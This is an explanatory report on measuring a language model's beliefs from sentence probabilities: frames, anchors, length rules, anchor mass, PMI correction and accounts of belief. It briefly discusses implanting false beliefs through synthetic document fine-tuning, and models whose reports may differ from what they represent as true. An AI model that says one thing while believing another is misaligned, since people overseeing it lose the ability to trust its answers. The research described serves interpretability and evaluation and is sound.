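# Can the likelihood a model assigns to hand-written sentences reveal what it believes?

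## Sentence probabilities and why beliefs are read from them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots use these probabilities to write, but a researcher can also read them directly. For example, a competent model assigns a higher probability to "The capital of France is Paris" than to "The capital of France is London", and the researcher concludes that the model knows the capital of France.

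Researchers now draw the same inference in much less obvious cases than Paris. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents to implant a claim, also leads the model to treat unrelated fictions as real. The researchers gave models the text "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" (Tavoxidine is a made-up name) and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the continuation. On questions like this, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before the training and a 53% chance after it. These percentages come directly from the model's probabilities, not from answers it wrote.

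A frame is a hand-written sentence or question with a slot for the item under test, like the one about Tavoxidine. Its anchors are the competing completions, in this case "real" and "fictional". A belief score is the share of probability that goes to one anchor when only the anchors are counted, usually averaged over several frames. The rest of this report examines whether this score reflects what the model believes.

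### From tokens to sentences

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", it may give most of the probability to "Paris", a little to "a" or "located", and even less to "London".

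The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule of probability. For three tokens it reads

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

where the bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Snow is white" is three tokens long:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.001 | −6.908 |
| is | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| white | 0.05 | −2.996 |
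| Whole sentence | 0.00001 | −11.513 |

The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. These products soon become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the sentence's log-likelihood. If the last word changes to "black" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the log-likelihood falls to −13.122. The first two tokens contribute the same amount to both sentences, so the whole difference of 1.609 comes from the last word. This difference means that the model gives "white" five times the probability of "black" in that position. The comparison of Paris with London works the same way.

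The probability of a single sentence is very weak evidence of what a model believes. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long true sentence will usually be less probable than a short false one. A sentence about an obscure person will also usually be less probable than one about a famous person. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ as little as possible, a practice older than language models.

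### Minimal pairs and the first tests of factual knowledge

In the study of speech sounds, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "let" and "lit". Researchers applied the idea to grammar when they began asking what neural networks learn from text. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested an older type of network on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb that follows has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. The network trained only to predict text did worse than chance on the hard cases.

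Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", and tested whether models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They scored complete sentences because some errors can't be traced to a single word. "Most students have ever lived here" is wrong because it combines "most" with "ever", and replacing "most" with "no" fixes it. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. GPT-2, the strongest model they tried, favoured the acceptable sentence 81.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. They cautioned that sentence probability can stand in for acceptability only if the pair controls for things like length and choice of words.

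*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) recently gave the first proper theoretical account of why comparing paired sentences works. It attributes a sentence's probability to two factors: how likely anyone is to want to express the message, and whether the wording is grammatical. Either factor can outweigh the other. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people on Earth seldom mention several moons. When two sentences carry nearly the same message, the first factor roughly cancels out, and the remaining difference in probability mostly reflects grammar.

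The theory predicts that log-likelihood should fail once the pairs are broken up. To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and measured how well various scores built from sentence probability separated the two groups. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here a grammatical sentence) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No score got above 0.75, though the same models picked the right member of a pair about 80% of the time. Sentence probability is therefore useful for comparing paired sentences but poor for judging sentences on their own. Using it to study beliefs also introduces a difference that grammatical pairs avoid, because they express the same message in different forms. Swapping "Paris" for "London" changes the message, so the probabilities partly reflect how often people express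 each one.

The move to facts came in 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that a model could serve as a database of facts. Their test, LAMA, turned each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", using one hand-written template for each type of relation in its main collections. They said a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing word. To measure this, they had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words and counted how often the right one came first.

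The large version of BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, performed best. For relations where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject, such as countries and capitals, it ranked the right word first 74.5% of the time. For relations where many subjects go with many answers, it did so 24.3% of the time. Across all 41 relations in the largest collection, it scored 32.3%, close to the 33.8% of a conventional system that had extracted facts from Wikipedia with generous help in matching names.

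Individual items are more instructive than the averages. For "Adolphe Adam died in", BERT gave Paris a log-probability of −0.5 and London −3.5, a ratio of about twenty to one if these are natural logarithms. For "iPod Touch is produced by", it gave Apple −1.6 and Nokia −1.7. The tally counts both as known facts, though Apple was only slightly more probable than Nokia. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, the model listed Rome and Florence at −1.8 each, with Rome first.

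Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that a model could answer correctly only because names appeared together in its training text. A technical problem arose later, because most current models read from left to right. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that fill-in-the-blank tests can understate what such models recall. Frames like Nutter and colleagues' suit these models better because they put the blank at the end.

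### What the method offers over asking

One reason to use sentence probabilities instead of asking the model directly is that some models may not answer. Developers first train a network only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces a post-trained model, the kind people chat with. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. But it still assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so a researcher can score a base model and its post-trained successor with the same frames.

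*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which one can get by having the model generate answers, from implicit knowledge, which any procedure with access to the probabilities can extract. Generated answers depend on how the researcher samples them and can change from run to run, while probabilities can be computed without sampling. Sampling can't replace them, because a sentence with probability 0.00001, like "Snow is white" in the example above, would take on the order of 100,000 samples to appear even once.

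Asking a model also tests more than the knowledge in question, because the model has to understand what it is being asked. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned the same grammar as any other model but would still fail the question "Is this sentence grammatical?". Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in practice. The models they studied mostly gave "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than "The boy tutored the nanny", yet many of their prompts asking about plausibility got answers no better than chance. Those models were small by present standards. Post-trained models now handle such questions far better, so the argument is much weaker for them, though it still holds for base models.

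A model's report may also be untrue. Training can teach a model to assert something, and the reasons it states may not be what produced its answer. Comparing log-likelihoods does not rely on the model's report, and it gives a degree rather than a yes or no. It also takes little compute. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a test that presents the model with a situation and six possible replies, and counts the reply with the highest log-likelihood per token as the model's choice, without generating any text.

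Two other methods compete with this one. Behavioural elicitation infers what a model believes from its generated answers, choices or actions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as though it believes it. They give the model tasks in which the fact matters, such as debugging code or making a rough numerical estimate, and a second model judges whether the answer relies on the fact. They concede that behaviour alone cannot prove belief. They use Nutter and colleagues' belief score for a different purpose, to check whether training has made the model's distinction between real and invented things less clear.

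The other alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of a text, such as truth, from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on ordinary factual statements and then applied them to statements that something exists. On the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probes distinguished real things from fictional ones with an AUC of 0.84. A probe doesn't depend on the model's choice of words, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, while a belief score needs only a few sentences and their probabilities.

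### Two readings of the same number

Two papers from 2026 describe sentence probabilities in nearly opposite terms. Hongler and colleagues hold that differences in log-likelihood can be used to "extract beliefs from a model". Their simplest method compares a statement's probability after the words "The following statement is true:" with its probability after "The following statement is false:", and classes the statement as true if the first is higher. They advise averaging over paraphrases. This is one of the uses they list in a paper mainly about how to build training games for models, and they seem to use "belief" to mean whatever the method returns.

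Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses surprisal, the negative log-likelihood, so improbable text scores high. Katz stops a prompt just before a rating on a scale, say from 1 to 9, and reads the surprisal of each possible digit. The digit with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the entropy of the probabilities across the digits indicates how uncertain that rating is. When asked how ecological a "bug" is in a sentence about a garden, two models with 14 billion parameters gave ratings of 7 or 8. When the bug was in software, the ecological rating dropped to 1 or 2 and the technological rating rose to 7. A smaller model rated everything 1, and Katz found that such mistakes could come with low entropy, so a model can look confident when it is wrong.

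Katz warns against calling these curves beliefs. Surprisal measures the probability of tokens in a context, and the safe interpretation is that it reveals "learned statistical associations". Katz notes that in the France example, the model may have learned that Paris is the capital, or only that "Paris" tends to end such sentences. Katz also speculates that surprisal might reveal a model's implicit beliefs more directly than prompting does, but does not test this or compare the two methods on the same tasks.

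The two papers agree about what the number is and how to get it, but disagree about whether to use the word "belief". The word matters because it affects what we can expect from the model. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, we can expect it to act on that when planning a journey, and to keep favouring Paris when the question is reworded. If it then says "London", we may suspect it of saying something other than what it knows. A learned association between "capital of France" and "Paris" doesn't support any of those expectations by itself. What further evidence would show that the model holds the belief, and then that it knows one thing and says another?

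## How a belief score is computed from hand-written sentences

Researchers make a choice at every step of computing a belief score, and some of these choices can reverse the conclusion about what the model believes, even when the model stays the same. It therefore helps to know how a score was computed before comparing it with other evidence.

### Choosing the claim, the frames and the test items

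The procedure starts with a claim that could be true or false, such as "Orrenhaus Labs is real". Nutter and colleagues made up this name and searched the web to check that nothing matched it. The researcher then writes frames, which are unfinished passages that any name will fit into, and picks two opposing endings, called anchors, for each. For example, the frame "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or imaginary? It is" has the anchors "real" and "imaginary", and the frame "Does Orrenhaus Labs exist in the real world? Orrenhaus Labs is" has the anchors "real" and "made up".

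Nutter and colleagues wrote fifteen frames and tested them on the unmodified Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. A frame passed if its average score for real things was more than 50 percentage points above its average for made-up things. Seven of the fifteen passed on both models. The frame "In truth, Orrenhaus Labs is", with the anchors "real" and "not real", produced no gap between the two averages.

This test requires items that the researcher already knows to be real, fictional or made up. The final set had 50 real things (such as penicillin and Mount Everest), 49 things from well-known fiction (such as Narnia) and 47 made-up names. The researchers dropped five other candidates because their scores from Llama-3.3-70B were on the wrong side of 50%.

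They therefore chose both the frames and the items partly because the unmodified models got them right. That is sensible for a test meant to detect changes after further training. But the unmodified models' high scores are then partly a result of the selection, so they are weak evidence of how well those models tell real things from invented ones in general.

### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the total log-likelihood of a whole sentence w with n tokens:

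L(w) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A researcher could compute the likelihood the model assigns to "Orrenhaus Labs is real" and to "Orrenhaus Labs is made up", and take the more likely sentence as the model's belief. The shared opening doesn't affect the comparison, but shorter endings and more common words still score higher. The true/false comparison by Hongler and colleagues avoids this problem because it scores the same sentence both times and changes only the prefix. They extend the idea to explanations by picking, from several candidates, the one that makes a fixed statement most probable.

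The mean log-likelihood per token divides the total by the number of tokens:

M(w) = L(w) / n

This removes the automatic penalty for length, but the result depends on how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the words, and a few very predictable tokens can raise the mean. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists an alternative that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, which is to divide by length in bytes. For whole sentences the choice may not matter much. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used sentence probabilities from older models to predict people's judgments of sentence pairs, and taking length into account improved accuracy by only 0.95% on average. The choice matters more for short anchors, where one extra token can double the length.

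The normalised share is the belief score for a single frame. If x is the frame with the name filled in, a is "real" and b is the competing anchor, then

share(a) = P(a | x) / (P(a | x) + P(b | x))

This score depends heavily on which word is chosen for comparison. A model might assign "real" a higher likelihood than "imaginary" but a lower one than "fictional", only because "fictional" is the more natural word in that position.

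The last kind of score is the probability of the word "True" after a proposed answer:

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer)

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, show a model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Their score, P(True), is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". The proposed answer is already in the prompt, so its own probability doesn't enter the score. But the model has to understand the instruction, and any general tendency to approve answers, or to choose "A", will raise the score.

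One of their examples shows how far these scores can diverge. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Proposed answer | Total probability | Per-token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
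| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 |

"Volvo" has a much higher total probability than "BMW Group", but "BMW Group" scores slightly higher after a correction for length. P(True) is above 0.92 for all four answers, including the two wrong ones. If P(True) were a degree of belief, the model would be nearly certain that two different companies make the same bus.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher gives a model the text "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or made up? It is". The model gives "real" a probability of 0.06 and "made" a probability of 0.05. After "made", it gives "up" a probability of 0.9, so the probability of "made up" is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The share of the two answers' combined probability that goes to "real" is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045) = 0.57, which suggests that the model leans slightly towards Orrenhaus Labs being real.

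Nutter and colleagues correct for length before they compute the share. They replace each anchor's probability with

P(a | x)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the anchor. This is the mean log-likelihood per token, converted back from a logarithm. "Real" has one token and keeps its 0.06. "Made up" has two, so it gets the square root of 0.045, which is 0.212. The share for "real" falls to 0.06 / 0.272 = 0.22, and the verdict reverses.

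Small details of the rule matter too. Nutter and colleagues also count the full stop at the end of each anchor, which makes "real." two tokens long and "made up." three. Another common rule divides the log-likelihood by the number of characters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, includes the space before the answer in that number. The table applies each rule to the Orrenhaus example, assuming a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after either anchor.

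| Length rule | "real" | "made up" | Share for "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.57 |
| Per token | 0.060 | 0.212 | 0.22 |
| Per token, with the full stop | 0.173 | 0.282 | 0.38 |
| Per character, with the leading space | 0.570 | 0.679 | 0.46 |

In this example, the uncorrected share is the easiest to defend. A length correction is meant to compensate for the probability that a longer answer loses through its extra tokens. "Made up" loses only a tenth of its probability through its second token, because the frame has just mentioned the phrase and hardly anything else could follow "made". But the square root then multiplies the remaining probability by almost five.

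Choosing anchors with the same number of tokens is better still, because then no correction is needed. Gu and colleagues don't correct for length on yes-or-no questions, since "yes" and "no" are one token each. They found that dividing by the number of characters slightly improved some models' results on these questions, but only by accident, because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

### The probability that goes elsewhere

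The two anchors in the Orrenhaus example have a combined probability of 0.105, called the anchor mass. Almost 90% of the probability went to other continuations, perhaps "a", as in "a made-up company", or "not", as in "not a company I know". The belief score doesn't show this. Anchors with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 would produce the same share as 0.06 and 0.045, even though a model with the higher probabilities would almost always continue with one of the two anchors. Researchers need to compute the anchor mass from the uncorrected probabilities, since the 0.272 in the length-corrected calculation isn't a probability.

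Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the missing probability could change a verdict. They imagine the worst case, in which all of it belongs to other wordings of the runner-up. The verdict is still safe if

1 − anchor mass < P(top anchor) − P(runner-up)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20 between them, so "whirlpool bath" would stay ahead even if all the other continuations supported the same answer as "puddle". With only two anchors, the condition is simply that the top anchor has more than half of all the probability. "Real" has 0.06, so the Orrenhaus verdict is far from meeting it. The verdict could still be correct, because the other continuations might divide between the two answers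 as the anchors do, but the researcher would have to look at them to find out.

The calculation also assumes that neither anchor begins with the other. A researcher who used "not" and "not real" as anchors would count some of the probability twice.

An anchor mass as low as 0.105 is not unusual. On Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues found median anchor masses below 0.05 for four of their seven frames. Researchers can raise the anchor mass by listing the possible answers in the prompt or by putting a few solved examples first. But Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answers made some base models less accurate.

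### Averaging, and comparing with known cases

Each frame gives one share, and Nutter and colleagues average the shares over all their frames and a small set of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. For F frames and S system prompts,

belief score = (sum of the F × S shares) / (F × S)

Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording. But a frame with an anchor mass of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.9, and the average doesn't show how much the frames disagree. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two shares of 0.5, although the model's answer depends on the wording only in the first case. Researchers should therefore publish the spread as well as the average.

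To be interpreted, even a good average score has to be compared with the same model's scores for real things such as penicillin, fictional ones such as Narnia, and names that nobody has used before. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave an average score of about 38% to a fictitious AI developer and its models, which Nutter and colleagues later taught it to believe in. Taken alone, that score seems to mean that the model doubted they existed but considered it quite possible, yet it had not seen any of the documents about them.

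Nutter and colleagues compare the two groups by subtracting the average score of the made-up things from that of the real ones. The gap was 87 percentage points on the unmodified Qwen3-14B. It shrank to 31 points, on average, when they applied synthetic document fine-tuning to the post-trained model. The gap is more informative than either average, because a general shift towards the word "real" could raise both averages without making the model any worse at telling the two groups apart. Known cases can also help researchers set the threshold between "real" and "not real".

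### Subtracting a neutral context

Some anchors are more probable than others whatever name appears in the frame. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction for this in *Surface Form Competition*. The title refers to different wordings of one answer competing for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed. A model may give it a low probability just because "bathtub", which isn't listed, is a more common way to say much the same thing.

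The correction uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more probable an answer becomes when the question comes before it:

PMI(a, x) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | neutral context)

For Orrenhaus Labs, the neutral context might be "Is this thing real or made up? It is". Suppose that after this context the model assigns a probability of 0.12 to "real" and 0.03 to "made up" (these numbers are also invented).

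| Anchor | With "Orrenhaus Labs" | Neutral context | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| made up | 0.045 | 0.030 | 1.5 | +0.41 |

The name halves the probability of "real" and multiplies that of "made up" by 1.5, so the corrected verdict is "made up". This method has no separate length rule because each anchor has the same tokens in both contexts.

The result depends on the choice of neutral context. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability with no context varied wildly, so they usually kept the last few words of the prompt, such as "because". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* mentions an empty string, a special token that marks the start of a text, and the word "Answer:" as options. If the Orrenhaus researcher used only "It is", and both anchors had a probability of 0.0005 after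 it, the ratios would be 120 for "real" and 90 for "made up", so "real" would again score higher.

The PMI correction has a mixed record even on ordinary test questions. Holtzman and colleagues tested it on the largest version of GPT-3, from 2020. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 58.0% with PMI, 43.8% with the per-token score and 33.2% with no correction. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a passage, PMI reached only 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for the per-token score. Gu and colleagues compared the scoring rules on fifteen base models and recommend PMI only for tests whose answers contain unusual words or phrases. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI generally reduced accuracy in models that benefit from seeing the possible answers in the prompt. Frames for testing beliefs usually name the possible answers, and current post-trained models handle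 such prompts well, so the case for PMI is weaker here than it was for GPT-3.

With PMI, the score measures which answer the name "Orrenhaus Labs" made more probable, which may not be the answer with the higher probability overall. If a model has learned to expect that most things people ask about are real, PMI removes the effect of that reasonable expectation along with any mere preference for the word "real".

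### What researchers need to publish with a score

A full stop or a neutral phrase can change the verdict on Orrenhaus Labs, so readers need the exact text of every frame, anchor, system prompt and neutral context to check a belief score. Researchers should also publish the frames they rejected and explain why, as Nutter and colleagues did.

Spaces matter because many tokenisers treat "real" with a space before it and "real" without one as two different tokens. A frame should normally end at "is", and the anchor should begin with the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions, either leaving the space at the end of the prompt or joining it to the answer letter. Accuracy differed by up to 11%. On one widely used test, joining the space to the letter moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

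For post-trained models, researchers need to specify the chat format, which includes the markers that separate the user's words from the model's and the point in the conversation where the frame ends. Nutter and colleagues found that real things scored an average of 94% on the Instruct version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, but only 77% on its Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They suspect that the chat format caused the difference, and they compare scores only within each version. Gu and colleagues point out that some models also need a start token at the beginning of the prompt.

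Anyone reporting a belief score has to state what the length rule counts, including whether it counts a full stop or leading space. They should also report the anchor mass for each frame and the number of frames and system prompts they averaged over. Leaving out such details has caused confusion in ordinary testing. Gu and colleagues found that published scores for Llama 2 13B on one set of science questions ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. The sources used different prompt formats, numbers of solved examples and length rules, and did not always specify them.

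Even with all this information, another laboratory may not get exactly the same numbers. The type of graphics processor and the number of texts it processes at once can slightly change the computed probabilities, which is enough to change the verdict when two anchors are nearly tied. If researchers publish each anchor's probability, and not just the winner, readers can see which verdicts are that close.

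## Why a likely sentence need not be a believed one

A belief score records the likelihood a model assigns to words, so a researcher can compute it correctly and still not have measured a belief. Inferring what the model believes from the score takes an argument that depends on what it would mean for a model to believe anything.

### Two accounts of belief

On the interpretationist view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025, quoted in Smolin and Wilder, 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). Suppose a model recommends penicillin for an infection, warns a user who is allergic to it, and leaves it out of a list of fictional drugs. The hypothesis that the model believes penicillin is real predicts all of this, so on this view the model has the belief, however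 it works inside.

For an interpretationist, the probability of "real" after a frame is one more piece of behaviour, and it is evidence of a belief only if it fits with the model's other behaviour. A model could give "real" 97% of the anchor probability for some drug and never act as if the drug existed. Its belief score would be high, but an interpretationist would say that it didn't have the belief.

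On the representational view, a belief is an internal state that represents how things are and helps determine what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. You can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from behaviour alone. This second reason has weakened since 2024, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted much of how the most capable models answered 16 different prompts about the same case.

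Herrmann and Levinstein hope to find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less certain, and that the model uses when generating text. They propose four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A tag can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know. If true beliefs help to explain why a model performs well, a tag that is usually wrong can't encode those beliefs. The test requires settled facts, so nobody can run it on "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Even on settled facts, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to check online or being something most Westerners believe, and a tag for either of those would also pass.

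Coherence means that the tags fit together. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same tag. The tag on a combination, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", should also fit the tags on its parts. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, because tags that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

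Uniformity means that the same tag, read the same way, works for every subject, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the tag helps determine what the model writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these standards for internal representations, but researchers can apply accuracy, coherence and uniformity to a belief score with little change. The use standard is harder to apply. The probability of "real" affects whether the model writes "real" because that probability is the model's output, but the score meets the standard only if the model's representation of the truth made the probability high.

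The accounts of belief as an internal representation and as a disposition to act are compatible. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider both in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models meet key conditions set by several theories of representation. But neither account equates believing a sentence with assigning it a high probability.

### The argument from likelihood to belief

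The inference that researchers make from a pair of sentences runs as follows:

1. The model gives sentence S a higher probability than its rival, S′.
2. S and S′ differ only in which of them is true.
3. When two sentences differ only in that way, the model gives the higher probability to the one it represents as true.
4. So the model represents S as true, which is to say that it believes S.

Premise 1 is a measurement. Premise 2 is about the sentences, and strictly speaking it is never true, because two sentences about the same world can't differ in truth without also differing in meaning, and people have different reasons for saying different things. In practice, we need to know whether the differences other than truth are small enough to ignore. Premise 3 is about the model and is harder to check.

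Premise 3 looks weakest for popular myths. Take the frame "A goldfish's memory lasts about three", with the anchors "seconds" and "months", which are both common words of similar length. Goldfish can remember things for months, and the idea that they forget everything within seconds is a myth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 passages with this opening continue with "seconds" and 5 with "months". A model that predicts text perfectly will assign probabilities of 0.70 and 0.05, so "seconds" gets 93% of the anchor probability. This will happen even if the model has an internal tag that marks "months" as true, because its training rewarded it for predicting what people write. Some of the 70 passages are by people who believe the myth and others are by people quoting it to correct it, but they all raise the probability of "seconds".

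People also leave out what everybody knows. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* that how often texts report an event is not a reliable guide to how often it happens. This matters for questions about what exists. "Ghosts are real" is probably a much more common sentence than "Penicillin is real", since hardly anyone needs to be told that penicillin exists. A researcher who compared the raw probabilities of these sentences could conclude that a model was surer of ghosts than of penicillin. Nutter and colleagues' frames largely avoid this problem by first asking whether the thing is real or fictional, which gives the writer a reason to state the obvious.

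### One answer in many wordings

A true answer can also get a lower probability than a false one because its probability is split among many possible wordings. For example, the myth about swallowed chewing gum has a stock wording, that it stays in your stomach for seven years. People have many ways of saying the truth, which is that gum passes through the body like most other things. The probabilities in this table are invented.

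| Answer | Correct? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in your stomach for seven years | No | 0.20 |
| It passes through you | Yes | 0.15 |
| Nothing happens | Yes | 0.12 |
| It comes out the other end | Yes | 0.10 |
| All other wordings of the true answer | Yes | 0.13 |

The probability of an answer, as opposed to a sentence, is the sum over all its wordings:

P(answer) = P(wording 1) + P(wording 2) + …

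The wordings of the true answer have a total probability of 0.50, so this model would give the true answer two and a half times as often as the myth. But the myth is more likely than any single wording of the truth. A researcher who compared it with only one of those wordings would conclude that the model believed the myth.

Holtzman and colleagues described surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same claim compete for probability. Their PMI correction helps when a wording is rare everywhere, but it doesn't add up the probabilities of the different true wordings. Comparisons of single sentences probably tend to favour myths, because myths often spread as fixed phrases, which concentrates their probability in one wording.

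### Negated sentences

A coherent believer treats a sentence and its negation in opposite ways, but early language models often did not. Kassner and Schütze (2020) found in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* that models such as BERT barely distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when filling in the next word. A model that completes both with "fly" has learned that birds and flying go together, which is not enough to count as believing that birds can fly.

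Current models understand negation far better than earlier ones did, but negated sentences are still not a fair test of what a model believes, because people seldom deny something unless somebody might think it. "Whales are not fish" is a common sentence. "Whales are not furniture" is just as true, but almost nobody has a reason to write it. The second sentence gets a low probability because it is pointless, and the model can still be sure that whales aren't furniture.

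Negation has also caused a method that seemed accurate to fail. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of probes that other researchers had trained to read truth from a model's activations. The original data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones, and the probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in data that included negated sentences.

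Belief scores need the same check, which takes little effort. Suppose a model gives "yes" 70% of the anchor probability after "Is Orrenhaus Labs real?" and also after "Is Orrenhaus Labs made up?". The two scores can't both be degrees of belief, because the claims contradict each other and the scores add up to 140%.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Some pairs contain the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." Neither sentence can score higher because it is shorter or uses more common words. Kauf and colleagues tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 on 1,215 pairs from three sets. They counted how often each model gave the plausible sentence the higher score and compared this with people's ratings.

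| Type of pair | Example of the implausible sentence | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The laptop bought the teacher | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Likely or unlikely, roles swapped | The boy tutored the nanny | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Likely or unlikely, one word changed | The actor won the battle | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Likely or unlikely, small extra set | The criminal is arresting the cop | 0.85 | 1.00 |

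The models were almost as good as people at rejecting the impossible and clearly worse at rejecting the merely unlikely. In the first two rows, the impossible events mostly involve an object doing something that only a living thing can do, and the pairs with unlikely events were also harder for people. Both could have contributed to the gap. Kauf and colleagues added the other two sets to test these explanations, and found that they accounted for only part of it. They also found that scores carried over well from active to passive sentences but less well to synonyms, such as "The instructor purchased the computer". This suggests that the scores depend on the wording as well as the event.

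These are old models, and performance on the unlikely events rose steadily with size, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The distinction still matters for beliefs because most of the questions researchers ask resemble the harder kind. For example, a company called Orrenhaus Labs could exist but doesn't. Plausibility also isn't the same as truth. A boy has surely tutored a nanny somewhere, and a model can assign that sentence a low probability without being wrong about whether it happened.

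### Why matched pairs work for grammar

The mathematics behind the account by Hu and colleagues shows exactly what a matched pair of sentences removes. They write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

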